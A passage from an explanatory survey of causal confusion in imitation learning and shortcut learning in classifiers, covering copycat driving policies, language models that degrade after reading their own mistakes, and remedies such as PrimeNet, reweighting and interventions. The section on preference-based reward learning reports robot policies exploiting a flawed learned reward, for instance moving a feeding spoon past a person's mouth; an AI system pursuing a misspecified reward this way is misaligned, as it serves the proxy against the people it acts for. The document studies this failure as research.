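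In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning did badly, and in the long run even random actions did better than all the learned policies. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and better still when they carried out four or eight actions between observations. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that cloning is safe if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in error.

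These are worst cases, and the walking robot in Foster's experiments also had continuous actions. But these cases matter for diagnosing causal confusion because the policies in the proof respond only to the current state and have no misleading cue to copy, so a policy that predicts the expert well but drives badly may not be taking a shortcut.

### Feedback in classifiers

Errors can also become later inputs in a program that reads a handwritten word letter by letter, using its last answer as a clue to the next. If it misreads a "g" as a "q", it is more likely to read the next letter as a "u". Ross and colleagues treat this kind of labelling as a simple form of imitation learning, and they applied DAgger to a handwriting benchmark as well as to video games.

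A classifier can also change its inputs by changing who uses it. Suppose a speech recogniser has 900 users with a common accent and 100 with a rarer one. It mishears 5% of commands in the common accent and 30% in the rarer one, and the same percentage of each group leaves each month. After a year, about 486 users with the common accent and one with the rarer accent remain. The average error has fallen from 7.5% to 5.1%, although the recogniser hasn't improved. Retraining on the remaining users would probably make it worse at the rarer accent.

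In this case, feedback hides the failure by removing the people who would have revealed it. The copycat car has the opposite problem because its errors keep producing the inputs it fails on.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Labels cows by the grass; fails when someone photographs a cow elsewhere | Reads each letter with the help of its last answer; one misreading can cause the next |
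| Policy | Picks a bag by the camera angle; fails when someone moves the camera | Repeats its last action; can fail on the expert's own road |

The robot in the lower left affects some of its inputs, such as the position of its arm, but not the camera angle its shortcut relies on. So it matters whether the network's outputs affect the cue, not whether the network is a classifier or a policy.

### Language models that read their own mistakes

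A language model belongs in the lower right of the table. It learns largely by predicting the next piece of human text, which is a form of behavioral cloning. When it writes, each piece of text it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's past answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then scored its answer on the hundredth turn. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

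Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history contained no errors, but became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Unlike Serval's model, which carried a wrong number forward but still added 1 correctly each time, these models got worse at the addition, so e was no longer constant.

One possible reason is that the writer of a page full of arithmetic mistakes is usually bad at arithmetic and likely to make more. A model that applies this pattern to its own output treats its errors as evidence about the writer, much as Ortega's model treated its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize was. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the models drift towards a personality that makes errors, though their experiment doesn't establish the mechanism.

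Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect and were equally accurate whether the history was all correct or all wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors didn't lower their accuracy. Removing older turns from the history also helped models that didn't reason first.

More recently, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. In *The Cost of Failure*, they report that the model succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions in the history, and in 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Much of this gap could exist because hard tasks cause more errors. They therefore paused runs partway and inserted one to three failed actions that had no effect on the simulated house. This lowered the success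 rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, but neutral text of the same length lowered it by 0.9 to 5.9 points, and the errors themselves accounted for only 1.9 to 3.8 points.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found that language models operating websites and desktop programs corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors they examined without help. On desktop tasks, the share corrected ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the corrected desktop errors took no more than two steps to correct.

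Because r is a probability per step, these shares are not values of r. If every error had the same r and half the corrections came within two steps, r would be about 0.3, and more than 99.9% of errors would be corrected within 20 steps. But nearly half were never corrected. Some runs probably ended before a correction could happen, but it seems likely that most errors are either easy or very hard to correct, so a single recovery rate describes these systems poorly.

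Recovery may also depend on whose mistake it appears to be. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) presented models with the same false claim labeled as the model's own thought, a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. They conclude that models miss their own errors largely because of the label rather than an inability to detect them.

### Rewards that fail when a policy pursues them

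A classifier can also acquire feedback when someone trains a policy to maximise its output. This happens in preference-based reward learning, where people compare pairs of behaviours and a network learns a reward r that predicts their choices. The usual model gives the probability that people prefer behaviour B to behaviour A as

P(B preferred) = exp(r(B))/[exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for behaviour with a high reward.

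Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons generated using a known true reward, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
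|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward should have used the absolute distance between the spoon and the mouth, but it used the signed distance. Both fit the comparisons well, but the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The learned reward gave this policy an average score of 277, compared with 124 for the policy trained on the true reward, so poor reinforcement learning didn't cause the failure.

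*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes this failure as causal confusion during reward learning. As with the copycat policy, the system creates its own shift in the data. But the copycat reaches bad inputs by accident, whereas the reinforcement learning algorithm searches for behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly. Held-out accuracy is again a poor predictor of how well the policy will perform, and in some of Tien's experiments, raising it made the resulting policy worse.

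## Do the same tests and remedies work for both?

If image shortcuts and causal confusion have the same causes, the same tests should expose both, and remedies aimed at those causes should help with both. Researchers have tried similar methods in the two fields, and in one case the same method.

### Tests for a shortcut

In either field, a model can rely on a shortcut and still have a low held-out error. The pneumonia classifier did well at ranking new X-rays from the two hospitals it was trained on, and Lee's drone policy predicted the expert's commands almost perfectly but failed all 60 missions.

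Lowering the held-out error can even make the robot perform worse. In their password task, Sobol Mark and colleagues added a training objective that made the network output the number of buttons the robot had already pressed. These counts became more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

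Tests that set cues against each other work in both fields. The cue-conflict images of cats with elephant skin tested classifiers this way, and Lee's input swaps tested the drone. Wen and colleagues devised a version for driving policies that take the last seven camera frames as input. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy was accelerating, and replaced all seven frames with copies of the latest one. The road ahead looked the same, but the car now seemed to be standing still.

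An ordinary cloned policy switched from accelerating to stopping in 66.43% of these cases. Some of those stops may have been sensible, since repeating one frame also freezes the other traffic, and a driver who sees a stationary car just ahead should stop. Chuang and colleagues also intervened on a policy's inputs and found that ordinary cloning merely repeated its previous action in nearly half of cases, compared with 16.18% for their method.

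A classifier that mislabels 40% of waterbirds on land in a test will mislabel about 40% of similar photographs later. A policy's score on a conflict test can't be read as its failure rate on the road, because the policy's own actions determine how often the conflict arises. Policies therefore also need closed-loop trials.

Closed-loop trials show whether a policy fails, but they often don't show why. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a simulator from recordings of real traffic. When they replayed the recorded movements of the original driver and all the other vehicles, the car reached its destination 99.8% of the time. When the other vehicles instead followed a standard car-following model, the same driver's movements led to a collision 17.6% of the time. A learned planner reached its destination in 9.3% of trips without a conventional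 controller to smooth its path, and in 51.0% with one.

Zhou and colleagues also combined a conflict test with closed-loop trials. In most recordings, the first second of driving largely determines the rest, so a planner can do well by extending the car's recent path. They kept the first second of each scene but added new destinations that the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight, which increased the number of scenarios from 3,888 to about 9,096. The planner's completion rate fell from 51.0% to 20.6%, or to 30.8% when the simulator always used the one of the planner's six predicted paths that ended nearest the destination.

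This drop is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because the planner's network never received the destination as an input. Without that input, even a planner that responded perfectly to the road would miss many destinations.

### One method for both problems

Wen and colleagues tested the same remedy, PrimeNet, on animal photographs and simulated driving. To use it, the engineer must choose a "key input", a part of the input that probably matters and doesn't contain the shortcut cue. For photographs, a separate program finds the most prominent object, and the key input is a crop around it. For driving, the key input is the latest camera frame.

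A first network, g, makes a rough estimate of the answer from the key input k(x) alone. The main network, f, then receives this estimate along with the full input x:

ζ = g(k(x)), and final output = f(x, ζ).

Each network trains on the correct labels. The main network can still see the grass or the earlier frames, so it could still use the old, harmful shortcut. But ζ is in effect a better shortcut, because it is already close to the right answer and using it takes almost no further computation. Wen and colleagues expected the main network to rely on ζ for the same reason that their regression network followed whichever curve its extra input made linear.

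The photographs came from NICO, a dataset that labels each animal's surroundings as well as its species. The classifiers trained on ten kinds of animal, each in seven contexts, such as "on grass" or "at home". The main test used all ten contexts for each animal, including the three missing from its training images.

Wen and colleagues trained each driving policy three times on CARLA recordings and tested it on 100 routes in dense traffic. The policies saw seven frames but no speed reading. A timeout means the car didn't crash but didn't arrive in time, usually because it had stopped and failed to start again.

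| | NICO accuracy, familiar contexts | NICO accuracy, all contexts | CARLA successes per 100 | CARLA collisions per 100 | CARLA timeouts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input only | 66.11% | 42.61% | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Key input only | 62.78% | 47.54% | 13.1 | 76.4 | 11.1 |
| Average of outputs for full and key inputs | 63.33% | 47.69% | 41.7 | 43.7 | 15.0 |
| PrimeNet | 71.11% | 49.00% | 49.3 | 39.4 | 12.0 |

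PrimeNet had the highest success rate or accuracy in both fields. It also did better on these routes than DAgger, which succeeded 42.7% of the time after the expert had labelled 150,000 steps. But DAgger did clearly better on two of three simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah.

The driving policy also passed the frozen-frame test more often, switching to a stop in 27.89% of cases. The rough estimate had the most influence when the car was about to set off, which is when copying the previous action does the most harm. It had less influence once the car was moving.

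PrimeNet cars crashed more often than ordinary cloned ones. Per 100 routes, timeouts fell by about 24, while successes rose by 15 and collisions by 9. A car stuck at a traffic light can't hit anything further along the route, so stopping the policy from copying its previous action exposed its other weaknesses.

Changes to the method had similar effects in both fields. When Wen and colleagues gave the first network the full input instead of the key input, accuracy fell to 43.92% on NICO and success fell to 37.1% in CARLA, both close to the results without PrimeNet. Replacing the first network's finished estimate with its early features gave 45.00% on NICO and 39.8% in CARLA. Late features gave 48.62% and 44.8%, and the finished estimate gave 49.00% and 49.3%.

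In both fields, the hint worked best when it was nearly a finished answer. We would expect this if both networks tend to use whatever is easiest, so it is better evidence for a shared cause than the main gains are. But the NICO results don't include any measure of variation between training runs, and the last two scores differ by only 0.38 points.

A network can also rely too heavily on a hint. When Wen and colleagues finished training the first network before starting the main one, timeouts fell further, to 9.8, but collisions rose to 43.4. They suspect that the main network largely copied the estimate and made too little use of the earlier frames. They also warn that a badly chosen key input could make a network perform worse.

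### When discarding the cue makes things worse

About three-quarters of PrimeNet's gain on NICO came from the crop. A classifier that saw only the crop reached 47.54% accuracy, and PrimeNet added 1.46 points. Similarly restricting the driving policy to the latest frame cut its success rate from 34.1% to 13.1%.

The policy needed the earlier frames to judge its own speed. Without them, it typically kept accelerating on straight roads and then crashed. The same frames also reveal the previous action, so removing them to hide that action hides the car's speed too. In the brake-light example, masking the dashboard worked because the light had no other use.

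Removing an input that contains a shortcut can hurt classifiers as well as policies, and how much it hurts depends on what else the input contains. The background of a photograph also contains useful information, and the crop lowered accuracy in familiar contexts by 3.33 points. But a classifier can usually recognise a cow without the field, while a driver can't judge speed from one still image.

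Big Picture Policies, a method from Sobol Mark and colleagues, keeps only the useful parts of a robot's history. An engineer names the events that matter in a task, such as a handful of marshmallows landing in a bowl. A vision-language model checks the camera images for these events once a second, and the policy receives the current view plus one frame from each event. If the robot misses the marshmallows twice and then succeeds, its input is much the same as if it had succeeded on the first try.

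They tested this on four tasks with a real two-armed robot. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Key frames | Past-token prediction | Full history | Current view only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in a set of drawers | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Replace a mug in a coffee machine | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
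| Sort and restack coloured pieces | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| Average | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

The vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer, which is too slow for some decisions. It also makes mistakes. It sometimes counted an empty-handed drop as a handful of marshmallows, so the robot signalled too early that it had finished. On the mug task, supplying the correct frame by hand raised success from 60% to 70%.

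With enough demonstrations of the mug task, a policy given the full history did as well as one given key frames. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that ordinary policies fail because their training data cover too few of the histories that a robot can produce. The NICO crop probably helps for a similar reason, since an animal without its background looks much the same in new and familiar contexts.

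### Similar remedies in the two fields

Wen and colleagues also tested or collected scores for several older methods on the same two benchmarks. Many of the methods follow the same basic idea in both fields, though the details differ.

| Remedy | NICO accuracy, all contexts | CARLA success rate, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.61% | 34.1% |
| Remove information about the shortcut | 45.23% | 31.2% |
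| Give more weight to examples that the shortcut gets wrong | 44.37% | 41.9% |
| Hide parts of the input at random | 43.77% | 35.6% |
| Look for a rule that works in every environment | 41.46% | – |
| PrimeNet | 49.00% | 49.3% |

The remedies rank differently in the two columns. Removing information helped the classifier but not the driver, and reweighting helped the driver much more than the classifier. The driving results varied by about 4 to 8 points between training runs, so the scores of 31.2% and 35.6% may be no different from ordinary cloning's score.

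**Removing information.** The driving method in this row is the adversary from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. One part of the policy summarises the observations, and another chooses an action from the summary. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the expert's previous action from the summary, while the first part is trained to make those predictions inaccurate.

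Taken literally, this would remove too much. The previous and current actions are nearly always alike, so a summary that revealed nothing about the previous action would reveal little about the current one. The paper solves this by giving the adversary the current action. If a driver repeats the last action 99% of the time, an adversary that has been given the current action, braking, can already guess that the driver was braking before. The summary can therefore indicate braking while revealing little more about the previous action. It only has to leave out details that would help the adversary in the other 1% of cases.

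In Hopper, the adversarial training worked as intended. A separate network could predict the previous action from the ordinary policy's summary and the current action with a mean squared error of 0.00038. With the adversarially trained policy's summary, the error rose to 0.00597, about the same as the 0.00500 from the current action alone.

The full method, which adds the information bottleneck, raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d. The experts' rewards were 1,780 and 2,428, respectively. When the adversary wasn't given the current action, the Hopper reward was only 322.

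These policies received short lists of joint positions. The paper reports that its gains on camera images were not yet significant. The CARLA result is consistent with this, since the cars timed out on 35.3 routes per 100, compared with 36.1 for ordinary cloning.

Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, pursue the same goal by adding a penalty to the training loss. They compared several ways to measure how much past-action information leaks into the policy, and recommend one that uses kernels, which are functions that score how similar two examples are. They report that a penalty based on this measure significantly outperformed earlier methods on benchmark datasets.

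The NICO method, ReBias, is closely related. It trains a small network that learns the shortcut, then trains the main network's features to be statistically independent of it. This independence usually does a classifier little harm because an animal's species doesn't depend on its background, but it can harm an imitator because the expert's action depends on the situation that led to the previous action.

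In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) discourage copying by reweighting the training examples so that moments when the expert changes action count for more.

One remedy for causal confusion first trains a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. This network does badly on the frames where copying past actions fails, so the method gives those frames more weight when training the real policy. The extra step takes less than 15 minutes, even on the largest dataset tested.

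In the 1,000-frame recording of traffic lights, copying makes 10 errors, all in frames where the light has just changed, while a policy that misreads the light 2% of the time makes 20. If each of those 10 frames counts W times, the weighted error is 10W for copying and 19.8 + 0.2W for reading the light. Reading the light has the lower weighted error once W is above about 2. With W = 10, the weighted error is 100 for copying and 21.8 for reading the light.

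These frames are also useful because they resemble those of a stuck car. When a light has just turned green, the expert's car is stationary and its recent frames show no movement, as they would for a copycat policy that has failed to set off. Giving extra weight to the expert's response therefore teaches the policy how to recover. In CARLA, timeouts fell from 36.1 to 24.8 per 100 routes.

Similar reweighting didn't work for Lee's drone, which still copied its last command. One likely reason is that a drone adjusts its velocity slightly at almost every step, so there are few distinct moments when copying is badly wrong.

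Image researchers use almost the same approach. RUBi, the reweighting method in the NICO column, also trains a biased model first, then reweights the examples with that model's predictions to train an unbiased one. Worst-group training on Waterbirds also gives rare examples more weight, but someone has to label the groups, whereas the copycat network finds the important frames without labels.

Reweighting can't help with combinations that never occur in training. The Waterbirds dataset has a few waterbirds on land, and a driving recording has a few changing lights, but NICO's training set is missing three of the ten contexts for each animal. This could explain why reweighting gained less than two points on NICO.

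Dropout randomly hides the earlier frames during training, which should stop a policy from depending on them. In CARLA, it cut timeouts to 20.3 per 100 routes but raised collisions to 45.3, so it had some of the same effect as removing the frames altogether. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, dropout did worse than ordinary cloning on five of the six simulated robots.

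Cutout, which hides random squares of each photograph, added about one point on NICO. Random hiding doesn't distinguish useful parts of the input from misleading ones. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* hides whole objects, but still doesn't identify which one is misleading.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which the same classifier works best in every environment. If cows stand on grass in one set of photographs and on sand in another, a classifier that identifies cows by the grass will work only on the first set. On the NICO image dataset, invariant risk minimisation scored slightly below an ordinary classifier. CAAM, which infers the environments, reached 46.62% accuracy.

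The idea faces a further obstacle with copycat policies. Even if an engineer collects driving records from many towns and in all weathers, the expert is driving in all of them, so the previous action predicts the next one well. This stops being true when the learner drives, but the recordings include none of the learner's driving. Some variation between recordings may still help. If the expert changes action in 1% of frames on motorways and 5% in cities, copying the previous action is 99% accurate on motorways and 95% accurate in cities, and a method that looks for stable rules could detect the difference.

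### Finding the real causes by experiment

A policy can act and observe what happens, which allows remedies with no close equivalent in ordinary image classification, where the classifier can't change the scenes it labels.

De Haan and colleagues use this to find out which inputs a policy should ignore. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. Training a separate policy for each would be impractical, so they train one network with a random mask that switches some inputs off. The network also receives the mask, so it learns to act on whichever inputs remain.

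They then try different masks in the real task. In the brake-light example there are two inputs, the road and the light, and so four masks. Suppose the car earns 10 points when it sees only the road and 0 with any other mask. A linear fit gives the road a weight of +5 and the light a weight of −5, so the method keeps the road and drops the light. The fit needs only one weight per input, so the same approach works with more inputs, such as the 30 in the Pong version, which allow about a billion masks.

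In MountainCar and Hopper, this search found the correct causes after tens of trial runs. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy by trial and error until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well in Hopper. In Pong, the search kept the ball and paddles and discarded the numeral that showed the previous action.

When no score is available, de Haan and colleagues can ask the expert instead. They run the policy with various masks, find the states where the resulting actions differ most, and ask what the expert would do there. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. But it didn't work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert doesn't reliably predict a high score.

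The method also needs each input to describe one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mathematically mixed MountainCar's three inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert questions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* later tested the method on more complicated robots with 100 trial runs. The method scored below ordinary cloning on all four robots it could handle and couldn't run on two others because they had too many inputs.

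Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, control how each demonstration begins, so they need neither scores nor expert questions. Once a demonstration is under way, almost everything in view is correlated because earlier events influenced all of it. At the first moment there are no earlier actions, so if the experimenter also chooses the starting state at random, a feature such as the brake light should not correlate with the car's position or the distance to a pedestrian.

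Their algorithm looks for state variables that are statistically related both to a given feature at the start and to one of the expert's next few actions. If it finds none, it masks the feature. The distance to a pedestrian would pass this test because it affects both what the camera shows and when the driver brakes, but the starting value of the brake light would not.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and under their assumptions, the algorithm never masks a feature that the expert uses. It may fail to mask some misleading features. The statistical tests take milliseconds, but the experimenter must be able to set up and measure a wide range of starting states, including some that might be dangerous in a real car.

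They tested the method on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and on a two-jointed arm called Reacher. A coloured mark in the corner of each image showed the expert's previous action. In both tasks, the algorithm's mask led to much better control than ordinary cloning. It worked almost as well as covering the mark by hand in CartPole but fell short of that in Reacher, probably because the network that extracted the features hadn't fully separated the mark from the arm.

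Image researchers also randomise cues, for example by pasting objects onto random backgrounds. But they have to decide in advance to randomise the background, while Pfrommer's algorithm automatically identifies which feature to ignore.

### Planning and practice

An agent with a simulator can also check an action before taking it. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) starts with a policy and a reward function that GAIL has learned from the expert. At each step, the policy proposes several actions, the simulator predicts where each would lead, and the agent takes the one with the highest predicted reward.

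To test it, they added the previous action to the inputs during training and replaced it with noise afterwards. The table gives average returns.

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,570 | 9,892 | 4,585 |
| Behavioral cloning | 209 | −297 | 160 |
| GAIL | 579 | 1,367 | 2,052 |
| GAIL with planning | 1,717 | 3,890 | 3,891 |

The cloned policies' scores are weak evidence about causal confusion, because with only four demonstrations the policies did equally badly without the extra input. GAIL is a better comparison because it scored 3,506 on Hopper without the misleading input. It therefore lost most of its reward by relying on the previous action, and planning recovered part of that loss. However, Qi and colleagues broke the correlation themselves by substituting noise, as someone might change the background of a photograph. Their test measures how much the policy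 relies on the cue, but not what happens when the policy's own actions feed back into the cue.

Planning also takes a lot of computation. In Hopper, the agent simulated up to 20 futures of 50 steps each, or 1,000 steps, for every action.

Zhou and colleagues instead let their planner practise during training. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network, which received the imitation network's features and the car's location, speed and destination. The reward increased for progress and arrival and decreased for collisions, jerky control and leaving the road. Training took about four days on eight graphics processors.

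The table shows how trips ended on the benchmark with changed destinations.

| Training | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Both | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

Practice almost eliminated stuck cars, and combining imitation with reinforcement learning worked far better than reinforcement learning alone. Some of the gain over imitation may come from the destination input, which the imitation planner's network never received.

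The combined planner also crashed or left the road in 49.1% of trips, twice as often as the imitation planner. PrimeNet's cars showed a milder version of the same pattern, with fewer timeouts but more collisions. When Zhou and colleagues made the penalties for collisions and leaving the road five times as large, the car left the road in 23.9% of trips, down from 26.8% with equal weights, but collisions rose from 23.0% to 27.3%.
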